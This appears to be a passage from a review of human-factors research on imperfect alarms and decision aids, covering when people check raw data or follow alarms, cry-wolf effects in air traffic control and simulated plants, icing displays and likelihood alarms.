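Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while also doing another task. On the fitted lines, a 10-percentage-point rise in PPV was associated with people following alarms without checking 7.4 points more often and checking them 5.2 points less often. When the aid was silent, the same rise in NPV was associated with people relying on the silence without checking 8.9 points more often and checking 9.0 points less often. The lines for following and checking cross near a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 60%. Schuler interprets these as the points where people switch from checking the aid to following it.

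People check more when the aid's output is less trustworthy, which agrees with the rule. The two switching points are much less certain, because only three of the articles reported how often people checked alarms and only two reported how often they checked silences, with about 20 data points each. The lines for following and checking also come from partly different experiments. On average, people followed 44% of alarms without checking and checked 59%, which adds up to more than 100% even without counting the alarms they ignored.

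Schuler's conclusion that people check appropriately doesn't follow from 70% being close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover point. The crossover point concerns performance and overall reliability, while the switching point is a PPV at which behaviour changes. The right switching point also depends on costs, which differed between the experiments. In the invented example, someone who accepted silences above an NPV of 60% would accept all of the 68% aid's silences, and its 8 misses would cost 160, more than three times as much as checking everything.

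A straight line also can't show the lower limit of the rule, below which people should ignore alarms instead of checking them. The alarm experiments of Manzey and colleagues give some sign of such a limit, since checking peaked at a PPV of about 0.3 under some conditions.

### An experiment in which checking did not pay

To test whether people learn to behave in line with the rule, Schuler had 125 students act as drone operators for 100 ten-second trials. In each trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair, for up to 10 points, and looked for threats in four photographs, for up to 5 points. They could see only one of the two displays at a time. An aid announced whether there was a threat, and participants could check by switching to the photographs, which were always accurate.

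The aid had a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40 in all five groups, but threats appeared in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of trials. This produced PPVs from 0.18 to 0.67 and NPVs from 0.96 to 0.75. Participants did not know these values and had to learn from feedback after every trial. (When Schuler disclosed such values in a later study, people adapted slightly faster.)

Tracking scores were 3.97 points lower on trials with a check than on trials without one. A correct decision about the threat earned at most 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing, so a check could raise the total score only if it lowered the tracking score by less than 2.5 points. By this threshold, participants should never have checked. They should have acted on every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5, ignored every alarm if it was below, and assumed there was no threat when there was no alarm. The estimate of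 3.97 is rough because participants chose when to check. If poor trackers checked more often, part of the difference reflects their skill rather than the effect of checking.

The table shows what participants did after alarms in the first and last 25 trials:

| PPV | Best response | Followed unchecked | Ignored unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Ignore | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
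| 0.33 | Ignore | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 0.46 | Ignore | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 0.57 | Follow | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 0.67 | Follow | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Four groups moved towards the best response. The group with a PPV of 0.46 moved towards following the alarms when it should have ignored them, but this mistake lost it few points. Ignoring an alarm was worth about 2.7 points on average, following it about 2.3, and checking only about 1.0, so even this group gained by checking less. All groups also accepted more silences as the experiment went on.

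In the last quarter, participants were still far from following the rule, checking between 40% and 65% of alarms and between 31% and 66% of silences. More practice might have narrowed the gap, but at least in the short run, people checked to be certain when checking was not worthwhile.

We can't confirm from the scores that the rule works. Every group improved by 40 to 50 points from the first quarter to the last, mainly on the tracking task, where practice alone would have helped. The groups with PPVs of 0.18 and 0.33 scored highest, although their aids had the lowest overall reliability. Schuler attributes this partly to better strategies, but also notes that participants lost points for the time they took to report a threat, and these groups had the fewest threats to report.

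### Probability matching and all-or-nothing strategies

If users can't or don't check, the rule is that they should act on every alarm or on none. Many people instead act on about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true, which researchers call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern in about 90% of their participants. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

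When most alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, matching the response rate to the PPV by guessing leads to more errors than acting on every alarm. If 70% of alarms are true, a person who acts on a random 70% of them will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while one who acts on all of them will be right in 70%. But a response rate equal to the PPV doesn't prove that someone is guessing, because a user who checks every alarm and reads the data correctly will also act on 70% of them, and will make no errors.

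Group averages can also make people appear to be matching when most individuals are not. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang (2023) gave 41 students a similar drone task with an aid whose PPV was 0.70. The average rate of unchecked compliance rose from 0.29 in the first quarter to 0.54 in the last, as if the group were slowly approaching 0.70. But by then about three-quarters of the participants were at an extreme, split almost evenly between those who followed more than 90% of alarms unchecked and those who followed fewer than 10% unchecked.

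Schuler and Yang call the second pattern extreme disuse, but their count doesn't separate people who ignored the alarms from people who checked them. The experiment with 125 students counted the two separately. In its two groups with PPVs above 0.5, nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms in any quarter, but 15 of the 50 participants still checked at least 90% of them in the last quarter. So most of the people who seemed to show disuse in the smaller study were probably checking the alarms.

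Across all five groups, the most common extreme strategy was to check nearly every alarm, though the number of participants who did so fell from 59 of 125 in the first quarter of the trials to 45 in the last. The number who nearly always gave the best response for their group, by following or ignoring alarms as the rule required, rose from 5 to 24. People learned, but most did not reach the best strategy within 100 trials.

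When the raw data are always in view, users can combine them with the aid's output in every case. They should require less evidence of an event after an alarm and more when the aid is silent. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

### Why people check the wrong cases

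People also weigh errors differently from the experimenter. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry grid of digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid indicated whether a 3 was present, and participants could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds. They won 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, whether they missed a 3 or reported one that wasn't there.

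With these payoffs, the rule gives the same limits for both verdicts. If the second look showed for certain whether there was a target, and the first had shown nothing useful, participants should have looked again whenever the aid's verdict was between 10% and 90% likely to be correct. Every verdict was in this range, with a 60% or 80% chance of being correct. But participants looked again more often when the aid reported no target than when it reported one, even in the group where both verdicts were right 80% of the time.

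The description of the task also affected how much people checked. The task was described to half of the participants as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the others as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The cancer description led to more checking, mostly among people whose aid produced many false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are especially reluctant to miss a critical event. That reluctance would be sensible in ordinary life, where misses often do more harm than false alarms, but it earned no points here. A designer therefore can't predict checking from the official penalties alone.

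Even experts facing real stakes can check the wrong cases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used an algorithm to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack and compared those estimates with doctors' decisions to test. Doctors tested patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and left others at predictably high risk untested. Ordering more or fewer tests overall would correct only one of these errors and could worsen the other.

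An aid that reports its confidence in each case could help users decide which cases to check, because that is more informative than an average PPV. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when an AI system's prediction was confident. They still gave the predictions too little weight, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. People who overrate their own information will also overrate what they can learn from a check, and will keep checking ambiguous data that should not change their decision.

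## What access to raw data does when many alarms are false

A common argument against aids that raise many false alarms is the cry-wolf effect, in which people may ignore a true alarm after many false ones. A user who has the raw data can check a doubtful alarm instead of ignoring it. In laboratory experiments, the effect almost disappears when people can check and have time to do so. It also seems to be weak or absent among US air traffic controllers, who always have a radar picture. But an aid that misses events can take more attention from other work than one that raises false alarms.

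### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who played operators in a chemical plant. Containers of the finished product passed a control station, where an aid showed a green light if the product seemed fine and a red one if it seemed faulty. Participants had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile they ordered chemicals, which involved some mental arithmetic. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, and a miss or a false alarm lost 2. Each correct order earned 1.5 points.

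The aid had the same hit rate (0.80) and false-alarm rate (0.40) as the one in the example of 100 cases. Each experiment had five groups, which differed in how many of the containers were faulty:

| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 18% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 54% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

All participants practised on 100 containers with feedback. The experimenters then told them how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections to expect, so even those without access to raw data knew the aid's limits.

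The 56 participants in the first experiment could not check the raw data. By the second block of 100 containers, the group with a PPV of 0.10 acted on about 16% of alarms, while the groups with PPVs of 0.70 and 0.90 acted on almost all of them. Of the 35 participants in the three groups with a PPV of 0.50 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and 3 acted on every alarm.

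Ignoring the alarms was sensible here because a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, there was no raw data to check, and it left more time for ordering chemicals. In a real plant, a miss may be far worse than a false alarm, so Manzey and colleagues recommend clear rules requiring operators to respond to every alarm, like those airline pilots have for collision-avoidance alerts.

In the second experiment, 80 participants could check any container by opening a menu, selecting the container and waiting two seconds for a heat image. The image always showed whether the product was faulty. A check took about eight seconds in total, during which they could not order chemicals.

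When people could check the raw data, they hardly ever ignored an alarm. In the two groups with the lowest PPVs, only two participants ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored as many as 90%. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.70. Only the group with a PPV of 0.90 acted on most alarms without checking, and only 5 of its 16 members did so almost every time.

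Access to the data also reversed the usual pattern, so that participants with worse alarms made better decisions. After an alarm, they decided correctly 98% of the time with a PPV of 0.10, but only 82% with a PPV of 0.70. Those with poor alarms checked nearly all of them, while those with better alarms accepted more without checking, including some false ones.

Checking left participants less time for their other work. In the three groups with a PPV of 0.50 or less, they sent an average of 61 correct orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 75 orders in a block of about 13 minutes, each order took roughly ten seconds, so an eight-second check used time worth a little over 1 point. With a PPV of 0.10, a check prevented a miss only one time in ten and was worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points, so by the checking rule, participants with this PPV should have ignored the alarms.

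The same arithmetic applies to a PPV of 0.90, where a check would have prevented a needless rework one time in ten. But participants mostly skipped the check in this case. They accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm but not a 10% risk of a miss, although the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made misses seem worse, or that people more easily excuse their own errors when they were following an aid.

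The third experiment made checking more laborious by having its 60 participants inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. By the same rough estimate, each check now lost participants 2 points, the most it could gain them even at a PPV of 0.50, where the alarm is least informative. Yet participants checked only slightly less than before, and just 3 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

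A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants also had to exchange the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The group with a PPV of 0.10 now ignored most alarms, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. The group with a PPV of 0.70 acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at PPVs of 0.30 and 0.50.

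Access to raw data can therefore suppress the cry-wolf effect, but only if people have time to use it. The size of the change is less certain, because the effects of access and workload come from comparing separate experiments with different volunteers. In the laboratory, the image was never ambiguous and acting on an alarm took a few clicks. In a real plant, acting might take a good deal of work, so operators would probably act on fewer alarms without checking them than the students did.

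### Why a few misses can matter more than many false alarms

Participants were more sensitive to errors in the aid's green lights than to errors in its alarms. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when the NPV was 0.98, but about 40% when it was 0.93. In a block of 100 containers, the lower NPV meant about four missed faults instead of one. The share of alarms participants checked did not differ significantly between PPVs of 0.10 and 0.70.

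Few of these extra checks were worthwhile. At an NPV of 0.93, checking a green light prevented a miss 7% of the time and was worth about 0.3 points, far less than it cost. But participants may have reacted to how common faults were as well as to the misses. Manzey and colleagues changed PPV and NPV by changing the share of faulty containers, so faults were more than three times as common in the second group as in the first.

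When participants could not check the raw data, the same drop in NPV had no visible effect. In the first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the highest NPVs let nearly all green-light containers pass. At an NPV of 0.41, where most green lights were wrong, the best policy was to rework these containers too, but only 2 of the 10 participants did so almost every time. Without evidence, people seem reluctant to act against an aid that gives no alarm, even when they know that it is usually wrong. Access to the data lets them check a container they doubt instead of reworking it outright.

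Extra work reduced these checks as well. In the fourth experiment, participants checked only about 9% of green lights at an NPV of 0.93 and about 30% at 0.72. In the third experiment, doubling the time each check took also reduced checks of green lights more than checks of alarms. Misses are therefore a particular risk for busy users, who readily stop checking the data when no alarm prompts them.

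The digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer kept targets equally common while varying the errors. One aid was correct in 60% of its alarms (PPV 0.6) and 80% of its "no target" reports (NPV 0.8), and another had the reverse. Among participants who thought they were screening for cancer, those with the false-alarm-prone aid often rechecked both kinds of report, while those with the miss-prone aid mainly rechecked "no target" reports. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that false alarms also make people doubt an aid's "no target" reports, whereas misses do not make them doubt its alarms.

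The statistics support only part of this. The kind of error the aid made did not significantly affect which verdict people rechecked. Dixon and colleagues suspected the same about false alarms, but Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect in any of their four experiments. There is stronger evidence that people doubt the aid's silence more readily than its alarms.

### False alerts in air traffic control

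Air traffic controllers can always see the raw data behind an alarm that is often false. Their radar display shows where the aircraft are, and a system called Conflict Alert warns them when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 of these alerts from US centres that control aircraft between airports. They classed 45% as false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres.

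Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Losses of separation were no more common where more alerts were false, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same team's conference paper on almost the same number of alerts from five centres.

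This is what one would expect if controllers judge traffic from the radar picture and use the alert as a backup. The display was always available, but when the geometry of a conflict made it harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received.

The study cannot show how the same controllers would behave with a more accurate system. Wickens and colleagues compared centres that differed in their false-alert rates, and probably also in traffic, airspace and local habits. Those other differences could hide a cry-wolf effect or create the appearance of one. With only five centres, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, so the comparison would not reveal whether alerts of that quality already slow controllers down.

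Early action by controllers also makes it harder to tell which alerts in field data were false. If a controller turns an aircraft just before the alert, the two aircraft stay apart, and a later analyst must decide whether they would have come too close without the turn. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which alarms are true.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) reached a more worrying conclusion in an earlier FAA analysis, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. They matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings from en route centres and from facilities that handle traffic near airports. Controllers gave no recorded response to 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of those near airports. Of the responses they did make, 67% came before the alert. None of the alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of required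 separation. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of the alerts were nuisances or unnecessary.

Their upper figure matches the 62% of alerts that got no response plus 67% of the remaining 38%. It is much higher than the 45% from Wickens and colleagues because it also counts alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already dealing with. Controllers were clearly right not to respond to some alerts, since 52% of the aircraft in the en route conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights that often had prior arrangements.

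The estimate may still be too high. An alert could have prompted a controller to look at the display and decide that no action was necessary. That alert would have been useful, but the recording would not show it. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what a controller knew when the alert appeared.

Allendoerfer and colleagues also found long delays. When controllers first responded after a conflict alert, they took a median of about 78 seconds to give information about other traffic and 88 seconds to give the pilot an instruction. The researchers think that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, and that the delays were not a cry-wolf effect. In the only three cases where the first response was an instruction that clearly concerned the conflict, the median was about 4 seconds.

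Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless warn that so many nuisance alerts can desensitise controllers. Their evidence comes mostly from other fields, such as medicine. One study they cite found that anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms in the operating room, but that figure doesn't show that anyone ignored an important alarm. Their own data can't settle the question either, because none of the alerts preceded an operational error. A cry-wolf effect would matter most when a controller has overlooked a conflict and only the alert reveals it. Such cases are rare, and a sample of a few hundred alerts may not include one.

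The two US studies may also overlap, so they should probably not count as two independent tests. Both cover five en route centres, and Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Christopher Wickens for comments on their data analyses.

Nuisance alerts can do harm even if they don't slow the response to true ones. Accident investigators found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. In one of the recordings, a controller had to pass on such a warning despite knowing why it was false. When the pilot asked why a normal approach set off these warnings, the controller replied that the system had the wrong altitudes for the area.

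In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) used 315 alerts recorded over 11 months to examine how common false conflict alerts were in West African upper airspace and what caused them. Controllers there also have tools that check flight plans, routes and altitudes to help them anticipate conflicts. Diack and colleagues warn that controllers might disregard alerts in general if frequent false ones sound the same as other alarms. Alert records can show how many alerts are false and why, but testing this warning requires data on how controllers responded to true alerts.

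### What checking takes from other work

False alarms interrupt other work, while missed events mean the user has to keep watching the raw data. Either could be more harmful, depending on how often the alarms come and how demanding the other work is.

Wickens and Colcombe compared two imperfect traffic alerts in a simulated cockpit. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for flying the aircraft, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, 12 pilots had an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the other, 12 different pilots had one that made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Both alerts were right in 75% of encounters.

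Pilots whose alerting system gave more false alarms and fewer misses did better at both tasks. Their average tracking error was about 11% lower, and their sensitivity (d′) in detecting conflicts was 3.38 instead of 1.89. They did show a mild cry-wolf effect, responding about a second later when the tracking task was easy. Waiting may have helped them, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain such a large gain in sensitivity.

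They attribute the better tracking to reliance. Pilots who expected few misses could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent and keep their eyes on the tracking task. They inferred this from the tracking scores, but studies that recorded eye movements support it. In the 2005 drone simulation, participants with the miss-prone aid looked at the monitored task more than people without an aid did. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports that these participants still performed worse on that task than the unaided group.

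Onnasch and colleagues tested the effect of misses in a flight simulation with 65 students, who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm. The other four had alarms that caught 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of the failures and differed only in how many they missed. Together with their alarms, all four groups detected more failures than the unaided group. With the poorest alarm, however, participants had to put more effort into watching the gauges and did worse on one of the other tasks, drawbacks that detection rates alone would not have shown.

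Several drone simulations by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens showed a similar trade-off. According to a summary by Onnasch and colleagues, people whose aid missed many events shifted so much attention to the monitored task that they still performed it well, but they did worse on their other tasks than people with no aid.

False alarms may not always do less harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe cite one earlier study in which misses also did more harm to concurrent work, and two that did not show this. In one of those two, the gauge experiment, false alarms impaired the detection of failures more than misses did.

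The aids in the gauge experiment were much less reliable than the cockpit alerts. About 70% of the cockpit alerts were true even in the condition prone to false alarms, and Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about applying their result to systems where most alerts are false. A designer might reasonably accept some extra false alarms to avoid misses, but at some point the interruptions will outweigh the benefit.

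An FAA simulation with professional controllers shows that workload can easily make access to raw data useless. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) wanted to find the lowest reliability that controllers would accept from the Conflict Probe, the tool for which Rein and colleagues had searched the literature for a standard. Eight controllers each worked alone through 12 runs of 50 minutes, with heavy traffic for part of each run. The team planned to vary the probe's reliability from about 60% to 86%. Because of a set-up error, the settings that should have changed it stayed the same throughout, and the team analysed only 6 of each controller's 12 runs.

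The team could still compare two places to show the alerts. Controllers were too busy to use alerts that appeared only on a second screen beside the radar display. When the alerts also appeared on the radar display, controllers took less than half as long on average to correct a poor altitude instruction. But observers thought these controllers tended to react to the probe instead of searching for conflicts themselves.

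Willems and colleagues conclude that controllers would accept a probe less reliable than the one in service. But the settings that lowered its reliability mainly added yellow alerts, which warn of less certain conflicts than red ones. In two of the three conditions with alerts on the radar display, none of those alerts were yellow, so controllers saw few of the errors behind the low reliability figure. When yellow alerts appeared there, controllers found them a nuisance, and one called the result "totally useless". But leaving them out misled one controller, who saw that two aircraft would pass about 6 nautical miles apart, just outside the 5-mile limit, and thought the probe had missed a conflict because no red alert appeared. The second screen was showing a yellow alert for the pair, but the controller was not looking at it.

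## How raw data must be presented to be usable

The controller who missed the yellow alert could have found it on the second screen but never looked there. Raw data help only if users can read them in the time available and see what they mean for the decision. The data must also be able to contradict the aid, which the on-screen map in Death Valley could not do.

Aircraft icing shows how data can fall short in each of these ways. In October 1994, an American Eagle airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana. Its flight recorder stored 96 quantities, including aileron position and roll angle, which later helped investigators find the cause. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) points out that none of this information was available to help the crew at the time.

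Showing all 96 numbers on a cockpit screen would have done little to solve the problem. Crews usually judge icing by the thickness of the ice they can see, but thickness is a poor guide to how the aircraft will handle because the ice's shape and position also matter. Bragg and colleagues therefore wanted to measure the loss of performance and control directly, since this is more relevant to the pilot's decisions.

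The ice that pilots can see may also be in the wrong place to reveal an error. In a survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 respondents said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see every surface, especially the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and any part of the aircraft can be hard to see at night. Pilots can't tell from a clean wing whether a warning about ice on the tail is correct. The autopilot can also hide the effects of ice by compensating for them until the aircraft is close to its limits.

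Some data take too long to read because the user has to watch them continuously. In the flight simulation by Onnasch and colleagues, a failure showed on one of four gauges for at most ten seconds. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) reports eye-tracking results showing that participants whose alarm caught only 69% of failures ended up looking at the gauges about as much as people with no alarm. They found about 75% of the failures that the alarm missed, compared with 51% in the group with the best alarm, though this difference was not statistically significant. Watching the gauges let the 69% group make up for the alarm's errors, but they did worse on the tracking task.

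An image that opens on request, like the one in the chemical-plant experiments, takes up people's time only when they choose to look at it. But when the aid gives no alert, people have no prompt from it to open the image.

### Organising information or recommending a decision

An aid can sort the raw data for a decision without making the decision. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an information aid of this kind with three decision aids. Their 18 participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it, while also doing a secondary task. The information aid listed the possible pairings, while the decision aids ranked the options or narrowed them down, in one case to a single recommendation. The aids were right in 60% or 80% of trials.

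When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did without help. When the aids were 80% reliable, wrong output reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60% reliability, it reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. The difference at 80% is probably because people with a decision aid had come to expect good advice and could accept it without comparing the options. People with the information aid still had to compare them, so they had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

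Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee a fully reliable decision aid to provide information support instead, or other tools that let users inspect and analyse the raw data. The advice to provide information support follows from the results at 80% reliability. The advice about other tools is an inference, because the experiment varied the kind of aid and not the tools for inspection. The results at 60% reliability show that well-organised information can mislead people if too much of it is wrong.

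Tools for checking may not protect everyone equally. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), participants did a similar task and were shown how to verify the aid's recommendations. They then completed 200 trials, in which 40 recommendations were wrong. They knew the aid was not perfectly reliable, yet some were more prone than others to follow it, and a genetic difference helped identify them.

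### Telling pilots where the ice is or what to do

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the same comparison with 27 professional pilots. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a motion simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. The displays' information was right 70% of the time.

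A wrong diagnosis matters because wing and tailplane stalls call for nearly opposite actions. In a wing stall the pilot should push the nose down and add power, whereas a tailplane stall generally requires pulling back and retracting the flaps. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that icing can cause, so pilots had some evidence to check either display against. But the shaking was brief and easy to misread, and pilots had to interpret it while flying the approach.

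Both displays helped when they were right, and both made pilots do worse than the unaided group when they were wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues give one set of stall rates, without indicating whether it covers one display or both:

| Condition | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, accurate information | 18% |
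| Aid, inaccurate information | 89% |

Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls in 100 encounters, while inaccurate information added about 59. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the overall stall rate is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39%, compared with about 30% without the aid. By the break-even formula used earlier, the aid would need a reliability of 59 / (12 + 59), or about 0.83, to do no net harm. This is a rough estimate because each group had nine pilots, but it is well above the usual figure of 0.70. Pilots had evidence that could have exposed the aid's errors, but it was presented in a form they could rarely use in time.

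Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, add an exception for emergencies. If a pilot has to react to a stall at once, a command may be better, even though it will sometimes be wrong, because the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis. A status display suits cases where there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. An impending stall near the ground is both urgent and dangerous, so the distinction doesn't settle which display to use in cases like that.

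### Alarms that indicate how likely an event is

Another way to make checking manageable is to tell users which alarms most need it. A likelihood alarm has more than two outputs, which might be green for normal, yellow for a possible event and red for a probable one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, Wickens and Colcombe called for more research on such graded alarms. These alarms show only how strongly the aid's own evidence points to an event, so they are not raw data, but they can help users decide which alarms to check when they can't check them all.

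Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared a three-stage alarm with a binary one, with and without access to the raw data, while participants also did another task. Only 43% of the binary alarms were true, and people acted on about 70% of them. The three-stage system raised alerts at the same threshold but divided them into red alarms, 88% of which were true, and yellow warnings, 29% of which were true. People acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings.

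Participants trusted the graded alarm more and did better with it on both tasks. Access to the raw data improved decisions about alerts with either system, but checking the data reduced performance on the concurrent task only with the binary alarm. Participants did best when they had both the graded alarm and access to the data. This fits the checking rule, since a user can accept an alarm that is 88% likely to be true and check only the less certain warnings.

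The advantage of a graded alarm over a binary one seems to depend on how quickly people can check the raw data. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage when they made the raw data slower to check. Changing the proportions of the different alerts did not affect performance either. Perhaps people with a binary alarm check less when each check takes longer, which would leave fewer checks for the graded alarm to save. But in the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people checked alarms only slightly less when checks took longer, so this explanation is uncertain.

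Without raw data, a graded alarm mainly prevents needless action. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students a binary, three-stage or four-stage alarm. All three systems had the same sensitivity and gave 68 alerts in 100 cases. The students knew what share of each type was true, but could not check individual cases:

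| System | Alert | Number | Share true | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. Neither the number of misses nor performance on the concurrent task differed significantly between the systems.

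The fourth stage may have helped by simplifying the decision, not by adding useful information. Students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so the best policy was to act only on alerts that were more likely true than false. With three stages, a person who did this would make about 17 errors, 2 from acting on false red alarms and 15 from ignoring true yellow warnings. With four stages the minimum is also about 17, because the amber warnings were about as likely to be true as false. Judging by their choices, the students made about 22 errors with three stages and 18 with four, so the extra stage seems to have brought them closer to the best policy.

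Wiczorek and colleagues similarly suggest that the students may have treated yellow warnings as green lights, which would turn the four-stage system into a binary alarm with a higher threshold. The error counts support this, because a binary alarm that stayed silent in the 34 yellow cases would also lead to about 17 errors if people acted on every alarm. But it would miss about six real events and give no hint of which cases to check. For users with raw data, that hint could be the main reason to keep the yellow warnings.

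An aid can also report its confidence continuously. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw updates on its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, was more likely to reverse a first response that didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

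Graded alarms and confidence displays cannot replace raw data, because both depend on the aid's own assessment. If a sensor fault causes the aid to give a wrong answer with high confidence, the display will discourage users from checking the raw data when they should.

### When the aid points to its answer

Augmented-reality headsets can show an aid's answer over the scene it refers to. The user then doesn't have to look back and forth between a display and the world, but may look less carefully at what the aid has marked. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this with 56 students, who searched a room for one of 48 similar objects built from toy blocks.

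Participants first studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched without help or with one of three cues in the headset: an arrow pointing to an object in the room, a small map marking the object's position, or a picture of the target that stayed in view. Each participant tried all of them. For half the participants, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. In those trials the target was missing and the arrow or map led to a lookalike, so the right response was to report that the target was absent. These participants were warned in the instructions that the cues might be wrong.

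When the arrow was right, accuracy was 89%, compared with 65% without a cue. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 13%. With the picture, accuracy was 80% in normal trials and 43% when a lookalike had replaced the target. People who rejected the arrow took about 41 seconds on average to respond, while those who accepted it took about 11. Warden and colleagues interpret the pattern as automation bias, made worse by how easy the cue is to follow.

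Other features of the experiment could also explain much of the difference. The picture was never wrong, because it showed the true target even when a lookalike had taken the target's place. People using the picture could compare it directly with the lookalike. The arrow suggested an answer without showing what the target looked like, so people using it had to check from memory. The map produced almost the same results as the arrow, although it stayed in a fixed place on the display and did not mark the object itself. This suggests that indicating a single location was enough to discourage inspection, whether or not the cue lay on top of the scene.

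An earlier experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, which Warden and colleagues describe, better isolates the effect of the overlay. Soldiers searched for targets with a cue that was 85% reliable, shown either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Headset cues also made soldiers less likely to notice dangerous targets that had no cue.

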